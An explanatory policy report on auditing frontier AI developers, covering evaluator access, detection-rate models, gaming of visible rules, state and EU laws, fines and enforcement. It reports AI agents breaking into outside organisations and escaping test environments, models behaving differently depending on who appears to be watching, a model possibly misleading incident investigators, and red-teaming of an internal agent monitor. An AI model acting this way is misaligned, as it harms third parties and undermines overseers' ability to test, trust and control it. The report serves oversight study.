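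Auditors can also observe less when they have little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got one week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they have no time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

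Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access makes it easier to copy the model. Developers can reduce these risks by having evaluators work on site or examine the model on the developer's own servers through a controlled connection.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

All this helps an auditor measure capability, but a breach also depends on how the developer responded to that capability. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company, with very rough cost estimates.

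| Level | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
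| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about what they can't test. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff in several departments. AAL-3 gives them authority to examine anything, and AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of how the company uses its computers.

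Audits at the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud, so *d* depends on whether the developer is hiding the breach. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of an AAL-2 audit and would lose 500 if caught. If the audit would find 60% of accidental breaches but only 20% of concealed ones, the developer's expected loss is 150 for an accidental breach and 50 for a concealed one. A regulator that measured its auditors' success on accidental breaches would greatly overestimate how well they deter concealed ones.

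When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. The team considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if someone funded the necessary research soon.

### Models that only the company uses

A frontier developer has many models besides its main product, including copies saved at different stages of training, research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly conclude that the main product is safe but miss a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

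Auditors can use records of computing use to find undisclosed models, because a large training run needs many chips for a long time. If the company can't account for a large share of its computing power, the auditor knows to look further. But reliable accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower levels largely have to trust the company's figures. Auditors also need to check that the model they tested is the one in use.

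In autumn 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators a closer view of their internal models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Embedded evaluators' access covers all three steps in finding a breach. They can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

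METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced in November 2026, gives four organisations access to particular projects:

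- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

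In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

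For capability thresholds, what auditors examine matters even more than these restrictions. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the evaluators would discover a missing safeguard only by chance, however much they taught OpenAI about its models.

### From seeing a breach to reporting it

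An auditor's finding deters a developer only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If an auditor finds 60% of breaches but can report only half of those, the effective value of *d* is 30%.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without approval. Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can describe what kind of material is missing and say whether it agrees with the removal.

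For an earlier report, METR used internal data and staff interviews and found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have learned this from public models. But Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors speed up too.

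Embedding auditors at a developer could make them more likely to see a breach but less willing to report it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He also warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees become their friends.

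### Gaps in the tests

Even an auditor with full access needs tests that cover the right level of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when the tests don't cover it. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level at which a test detects an ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

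Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is high where evaluators have many good tests. As AI improves, it passes through more of the scale and gives the tests more chances to detect that it has crossed the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is

e^(−(detection rate × length of scale above the threshold))

If the rate changes partway up the scale, the products for each part are added. The paper's results match a rate of 2 per level for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. If weak tests cover the whole scale, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

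Now suppose evaluators have few tests for anything beyond level 6, so the rate there falls to 0.1. The chance of a miss with weak testing becomes e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%. Strong tests up to level 6 reduce it to 9%. If the threshold is at level 8, the chance of a miss is about 82% for both kinds of evaluator, because both have few tests at that level and even excellent tests for milder dangers don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold for severe ones.

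Even when evaluators notice that AI has crossed the threshold, they may notice late. When tests cover the whole capability scale, strong testing detects the crossing after AI has advanced 0.5 levels past the threshold on average, and weak testing after 1.5 levels. If AI advances one level every three months, those delays are about six weeks and four and a half months. If evaluators concentrate on the most severe dangers and leave a gap just above the threshold, the delay grows by about one level.

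An early-warning margin makes a missed alarm less likely. In the example with few tests beyond level 6, weak tests have a 41% chance of never triggering an alarm set at level 5. Moving the alarm to level 3 cuts that chance to 15%, because the model passes through two more levels that evaluators test. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the abilities of current models and tests for more severe dangers.

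The numbers are only illustrative, and real tests can also exaggerate danger. The mathematical model treats tests as independent, although an AI model that can recognise one test may recognise the next. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder for testers to notice.

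Test results also may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An auditor can therefore measure a model's test performance precisely and still be quite unsure whether the model is above a threshold.

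### Better measurement can shrink the buffer and reduce breaches

Better measurement affects a developer's safety buffer in two opposite ways. It raises *d*, and therefore the expected loss from a breach, so the developer stays further from the threshold. It also lowers σ, the developer's uncertainty about its own model, so the developer can safely move closer.

Some improvements lower σ or raise *d*, but not both. If a developer improves its private tests, σ falls but *d* doesn't change. If an auditor gains access to records and staff, *d* rises but the developer learns nothing new about its model. Outside tests can do both if the developer also sees the results.

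The next table applies the buffer formula for a fixed penalty, starting with *R* = 5 and σ = 1. *R* is the expected loss from a breach divided by the value of one standard deviation of capability, so it doubles when *d* doubles or σ halves.

| Change | *R* | Best buffer | Chance of overshoot | Crossing pays if the developer can aim higher than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.18 | 12% | 3.2 above the threshold |
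| *d* doubles | 10 | 1.66 | 5% | 7.9 above |
| σ halves | 10 | 0.83 | 5% | 3.9 above |
| Both | 20 | 1.02 | 2% | 8.8 above |

With both improvements, the buffer shrinks from 1.18 to 1.02, but the chance of overshoot falls from 12% to 2%. A regulator that judged safety by the size of the buffer would think safety had got worse. To interpret a smaller buffer, the regulator needs to know whether the developer has become less careful or better informed.

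In the last column, a developer that could build a model 5 units above the threshold would deliberately cross it at the start. Halving σ wouldn't change that, but doubling *d* would lead the developer to keep a buffer. More accurate private tests prevent accidental breaches, but deterring deliberate ones depends mainly on what outsiders can find out.

### Effort goes where auditors look

An auditor may examine some dangers much more closely than others, although the formula treats *d* as a single number. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies audits that use differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published statistics to protect the people in the data. A fixed privacy budget limits the total accuracy, so a more accurate figure for one kind of harm means less accurate figures for others. The auditor also has limited capacity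 to follow up on the results. The developer chooses where to work on safety, knowing how the auditor has divided the privacy budget and the follow-up capacity.

In one example, a system causes three kinds of harm, A, B and C. Each starts at 1, but the auditor considers A three times as important as the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm to about 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on A, the developer doubles its work on A and reduces it to 0.69, but almost stops working on B and C, which fall only to 0.95.

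Concentrating the audit reduces total harm from 4.19 to 3.97 when A is counted three times, but raises it from 2.51 to 2.59 when all three dangers are counted equally. It therefore helps only if the auditor is right about which danger matters most. Burnat and Davidson likewise find that a developer's strategic response can make the outcome better or worse, depending on the case.

The paper doesn't claim that anyone already audits AI harms in this way, but the incentive can arise without differential privacy. If auditors are known to test thoroughly for hacking and only briefly for biological weapons, a developer has more reason to spend on hacking safeguards. An auditor could weaken this incentive by keeping its choice of subjects secret until it arrives.

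Developers can also meet visible requirements without doing much about the danger. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI company that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability. The company meets the standard exactly, because greater auditability costs money and makes its failures easier to prove. If it also spends less on reducing harm than would be best for society, the paper calls the result proxy compliance.

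In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing to reduce it.

| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Customers find it hard to switch, no independent audits | 37% |
| Customers can switch more easily, no independent audits | 27% |
| Customers can switch more easily, strong independent audits | 0% |

The company meets the same visible standard in all three situations, so auditors can't tell from its paperwork which one it is in. Easier switching helps because customers who can leave have more reason to look for problems. The audits in this example are strong enough to eliminate the harm even if customers can't easily switch. Real audits would rarely be that strong, but the example shows why regulators shouldn't treat complete documentation as evidence that safeguards work.

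### Clearer rules and firms near the line

A regulator might hope to improve detection by making the threshold clearer. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates what could happen if firms learn to exploit that clarity. The data are entirely synthetic, and the costs, profits and harms of each strategy are assumed, not estimated from any real industry.

Each simulated market has 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly. The firms learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. Each version of the simulation ran 30 times, and the outcome measured was the share of firms just inside the legal limit near the end of each run.

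| Version | Share just inside the limit | Share breaking the rule | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| Clear rule | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 |
| Clear rule with random margins and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 |

Under the clear rule, more firms bunched near the limit and more of them broke it. The version with safeguards randomised the audit margins so that firms couldn't learn exactly where scrutiny began. It also triggered an intervention when there were signs of actual harm, even if a firm was formally within the rule. The expected number of audits stayed the same.

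He then removed parts of this version in 12 further runs. Removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random margins raised it only to 0.179. With neither safeguard, raising the audit rate from 12% to 16% left harm at 0.196. In this simulation, the outcome check mattered much more than random margins or extra audits.

He's clear rules improve information, but they also make it easier for firms to copy each other and adjust quickly. These other effects may explain why violations increased, even though better information reduces accidental breaches in the buffer formula. When He changed only the precision of the regulator's measurements, the share just inside the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.367 under the vague rule. Most of the bunching therefore came from the other assumed effects of clarity.

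The result also depends on how "near" is defined. With a band nearly twice as wide, the safeguards no longer reduced the share of firms inside it. The simulation shows that clear rules can encourage bunching under plausible assumptions, but it does not show how much bunching to expect from AI developers.

### When the readings bunch

How firms behave can differ from how they appear to the regulator, so bunching in measurements needn't mean bunching in behaviour. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, industrial plants had to pay for a pollution audit, and each plant chose its own auditor. In their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues checked the audit results by taking their own measurements.

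The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, but the plants' actual pollution did not. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, when the true figure was 59%. If all the plants they reported were real violators, the audits exposed only about 12% of violating plants, so a violator that was certain to be audited would still probably go unreported.

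Duflo and colleagues then changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors of these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the changes were tested together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

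AI developers choose their evaluators and can decline to invite a critical one back. A dangerous capability is also harder to remeasure than chimney smoke, so a second auditor might not be able to prove that the first was wrong. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they assess, but an auditor can depend on a client without owning shares in it. If published test results started to cluster just below a threshold, a regulator would have to check that the tests were accurate before concluding that developers were keeping their models' capabilities just below it.

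### Detection between audits

Incident reports and whistleblowers can shorten the time between a breach and its discovery. Suppose random audits take place once a year on average and each finds a continuing breach 60% of the time. The average time to discovery is then 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. If reports from staff, customers or victims would independently expose the same breach after a year on average, the average time to discovery falls to 1/(0.6 + 1) years, or seven and a half months.

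The dates of several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long unauthorised behaviour by AI models can go unnoticed or undisclosed. None of these incidents involved a developer breaching a capability threshold.

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.
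- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, began an evaluation on 25 July in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope. It told OpenAI nine days later, on 3 August, as OpenAI reports.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Three or four months may therefore have passed before the public learned of the earliest breach.

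In the Hugging Face case, the victim publicly disclosed the incident before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. Such delays are known only from incidents that someone discovered and disclosed, so they may understate how long such behaviour usually stays hidden.

Employees are the people most likely to notice a breach with no visible victim. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make interviews and tips less useful to auditors.

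According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Brundage and colleagues would go further at the highest assurance levels by paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing use. These rewards can help an auditor find a model that the company never disclosed, but they don't make the auditor better at testing models.

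## The audits and penalties that developers face

No American law on frontier AI in force in December 2026 requires developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to an overview by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The European Union can already test developers' models, but its only known enforcement against the largest developers so far has been to send them written questions. Several other schemes are voluntary or still proposals.

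| Rule | Applies to | Who checks | How often | What they may see | Largest penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No audits; risk summaries every three months | Published frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
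| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | No set schedule | Auditors' qualifications and procedures | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors who want state accreditation | Government Operations Agency | Yearly report from each accredited auditor | Auditors' methods, governance and funding | Loss of accreditation | Signed; criteria due by May 2027 |
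| California, executive order N-9-26 | State agencies | Governor | One set of recommendations | – | None | Yes, but its recommendations are not law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | No audits; risk summaries every quarter | Disclosure statements, incident reports, risk summaries | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | From 1 January 2027 |
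| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent auditors | Yearly | Evidence of compliance | Tam gives no figure | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Office | When it chooses | Documents and the models themselves | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
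| White House accord | Companies that signed | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No binding schedule | No binding right of access | None | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
| US FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Evaluators embedded in the company | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | No, a bill |
| Australia's plan | Frontier AI companies operating there | New regulator; independent evaluators | Not settled | Models and incident reports | "Significant", amount not settled | No, announced November 2026 |

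### Reports to California and New York

SB 53 depends on what developers publish and report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents every frontier developer must report within 15 days. They include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model using deception to get around its developer's safety controls. The list does not include a model turning out more capable than planned. The state would probably learn of this, if at all, from the developer's own risk summary or the report it publishes on release.

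California's SB 1047 would have required third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, left the audits out (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without audits, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

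*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is more positive. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. On this view, the law mainly produces evidence for later policy. But California so far relies much more on trust than on verification, and Singer and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

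New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. According to a guide in the National Law Review, it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can't stay under the limit by moving computation to after the main training run. Developers must also keep the unredacted versions of their safety documents for five years, so investigators can examine them later. SB 53 has the same rules on counting computation and keeping documents.

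Both laws penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, which makes a company's voluntary capability threshold close to a legal one. But the company can still change the framework, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise that threshold, but it would have to explain why publicly.

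### Rules for auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026 together with SB 813, will require auditors who check AI companies' compliance with California law to register with the state. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, an auditor may not have a financial or other interest likely to impair its objectivity, and may not review its own earlier work. People cannot work on an audit if they were responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

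SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of accredited auditors, called independent verification organisations. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This incentive probably attracts the wrong companies for detecting breaches, because a developer that expects to pass gains some legal protection, while one that knows it is in breach would be paying an auditor to record the evidence against it.

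### Audits of a policy and tests of a model

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, or test whether a model is above a capability threshold. Only the test measures how far the model is from the threshold.

In the earlier example, where the threshold is 60 on a 100-point test of hacking skill, the developer might measure its new model at 57. A policy audit would confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the score and got the required approvals. But an outside team with better prompts might get the same model to score 62. The model would then be above the threshold without the safeguards, even though the developer had followed its policy.

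Illinois's annual audits and those covered by AB 1405 are compliance audits. They can find a missing safeguard, which is enough when everybody agrees that the model is above the threshold. They are much less likely to find that a model has crossed the threshold without the developer noticing.

The EU has the strongest powers to test models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also trigger an investigation by issuing an alert about a model (The Next Web, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

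Until those are ready, the EU mostly relies on developers' statements and on the outside experts whom developers of very capable models must bring in. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about evaluation results and compute use. Verifying compute use matters because the regulator largely relies on what developers report even for the 10²⁵ threshold, which is the easiest to check.

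Governments may require more testing. Newsom's executive order of 18 September convened an expert group, and he released its recommendations in November. Under these, California would set safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training would cover models that are never released to the public. Australia's plan would require companies to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet decided what this involves or which models it covers.

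### What the fines amount to

A breach pays when the gain exceeds the detection probability times the loss if caught, *g* > *pL*. Suppose for now that the fine is the whole loss. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million the percentage applies, and 3% of a year is

0.03 × 365 = 10.95 days of revenue

The expected fine is about five and a half days of revenue if the chance of detection is 50%, and just over a day and a half if it is 15%, as in the earlier examples.

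Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%, and the company could launch it sooner by leaving out required safeguards. Each day gained is worth a tenth of a day's revenue, so the breach is profitable if it brings the launch forward by more than 55 days at a 50% detection probability, or by more than 16 days at 15%. Growth makes the maximum fine smaller relative to current revenue, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue.

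American state fines are fixed amounts, so their burden depends much more on the size of the company. The next table assumes annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent revenue | Expected fine at *p* = 50% | Expected fine at *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $750 million | $225 million |
| New York, further violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $1.5 million | $450,000 |
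| New York, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | $500,000 | $150,000 |

More audits wouldn't help much in California, because even if the state detected every breach, a single $1 million fine couldn't deter a breach worth $2 million to the developer. The state would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU maximum. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine equals only about 17 hours of revenue.

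The fines also give developers little reason to keep a safety buffer. Under the fixed-penalty formula, a buffer is worthwhile only if the expected loss is more than about 2.5 times the value of one standard deviation of capability. At a 50% detection probability, the maximum EU fine meets that condition only if that value is below 0.6% of annual revenue, or $300 million for this company. A single $1 million state fine meets it only if the value is below about $200,000. A noticeably more capable model is probably worth more than that to a frontier developer, so if developers do keep buffers, fines are probably not the reason.

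### Losses beyond the fine

A fine looks smaller than it is when compared with revenue, because companies pay fines out of profits or investors' money. For a company with a 10% profit margin, an EU fine of 3% of revenue takes 30% of a year's profit. Frontier developers may have little profit to draw on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which he considers the current leader of the AI race, had just recorded two profitable quarters in a row.

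The gain from a breach also has to be measured in profit. If running costs equal half of the extra revenue from an early launch, the 55 days in the example become 110.

Losing access to a market could cost far more than a fine. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. If a company earned 20% of its revenue in the EU and lost all of it for six months, it would lose about 37 days of total revenue, more than three times the maximum fine. Together with the fine, this loss would make the breach in the example unprofitable unless the breach brought the launch forward by about eight months, even before allowing for running costs. The threat deters a company only if it believes the Commission would shut out a product that many European businesses use.

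Governments can also restrict a model without a statute. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, apparently because of concerns about its cyber capabilities and a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observes that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Such pressure can be expensive for a developer, but it gives the developer little reason to stay below any particular capability level, since nobody has specified one.

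Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets private parties sue over a breach of its safety rules, although California lets employees sue over retaliation. Developers can still be sued under other laws. Many American states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have brought or are considering cases about AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). These cases generally rely on consumer protection law. States bring them in response to harm or intrusion, so they add little to a developer's expected loss from breaching a safety rule when nobody is hurt.

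Reputation matters more when a company is about to sell shares to the public, as Karpf says Anthropic was preparing to do. A finding against such a company could lower its share price long before a regulator set a fine.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

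On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't seem to know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that can miss such attacks will find it even harder to notice a model that is slightly too capable, because there is no victim who might complain.

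The Commission always starts with information requests and can open investigations afterwards, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. But the Commission has shown that it will fine a large technology company, though under a different law. In July 2026 it imposed penalties of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act.

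On 17 November, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect. In *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the unit to provide technical expertise to other investigations too. The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November. James had already asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, described in Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Because the RAISE Act does not provide for audits, these reports may be the state's best chance of discovering a breach that a developer hides.

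Developers have almost no record from which to estimate *p*, the probability of an audit. In Lukyanov's model, a firm that sees no audits gradually concludes that the inspector can't carry them out. For the new agencies in Brussels and New York, completing a first investigation may therefore influence developers more than the size of the fine that follows.

Australia is considering how to get developers to report on themselves. After OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, a review of the incident recommended exploring limits on how the authorities can use what a company discloses about incidents and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendation but did not include these limits in its November plan. The limits would make it less risky for a developer to admit that it had overshot a capability threshold.

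### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. Other leading AI companies then promised independent evaluations too. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but no government can enforce it.

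Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators access, on the different terms described in the previous section. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one on AI that automates AI research. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders would have struggled to do any of this a year earlier. But the reviews assess Anthropic's own analysis, and the exercise at OpenAI tested a safeguard, so neither replaces an independent measurement of how close a model is to a threshold.

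The companies could also withdraw these arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. His proposals would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would also embed outside evaluators in frontier companies.

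Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled so far. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but with 56 of 100 Senate seats they need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours considers the 60 votes achievable and the override very difficult, but thinks Congress might attach some measures to bills that have to pass.

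### Objections to relying on auditors

Auditors may become too close to the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. The Next Web describes an incident investigation in which the company being investigated also paid for the work and supplied the AI model that helped analyse the evidence. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident.

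AB 1405's independence rules cover shareholdings and recent employees, but a developer that commissions a voluntary audit can still choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. In the Gujarat experiment, false reports fell after researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. California could do the same once audits are compulsory, but it would still have to draw on a small group of experts who often change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, members of its writing and advisory groups have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' SB 53 reports.

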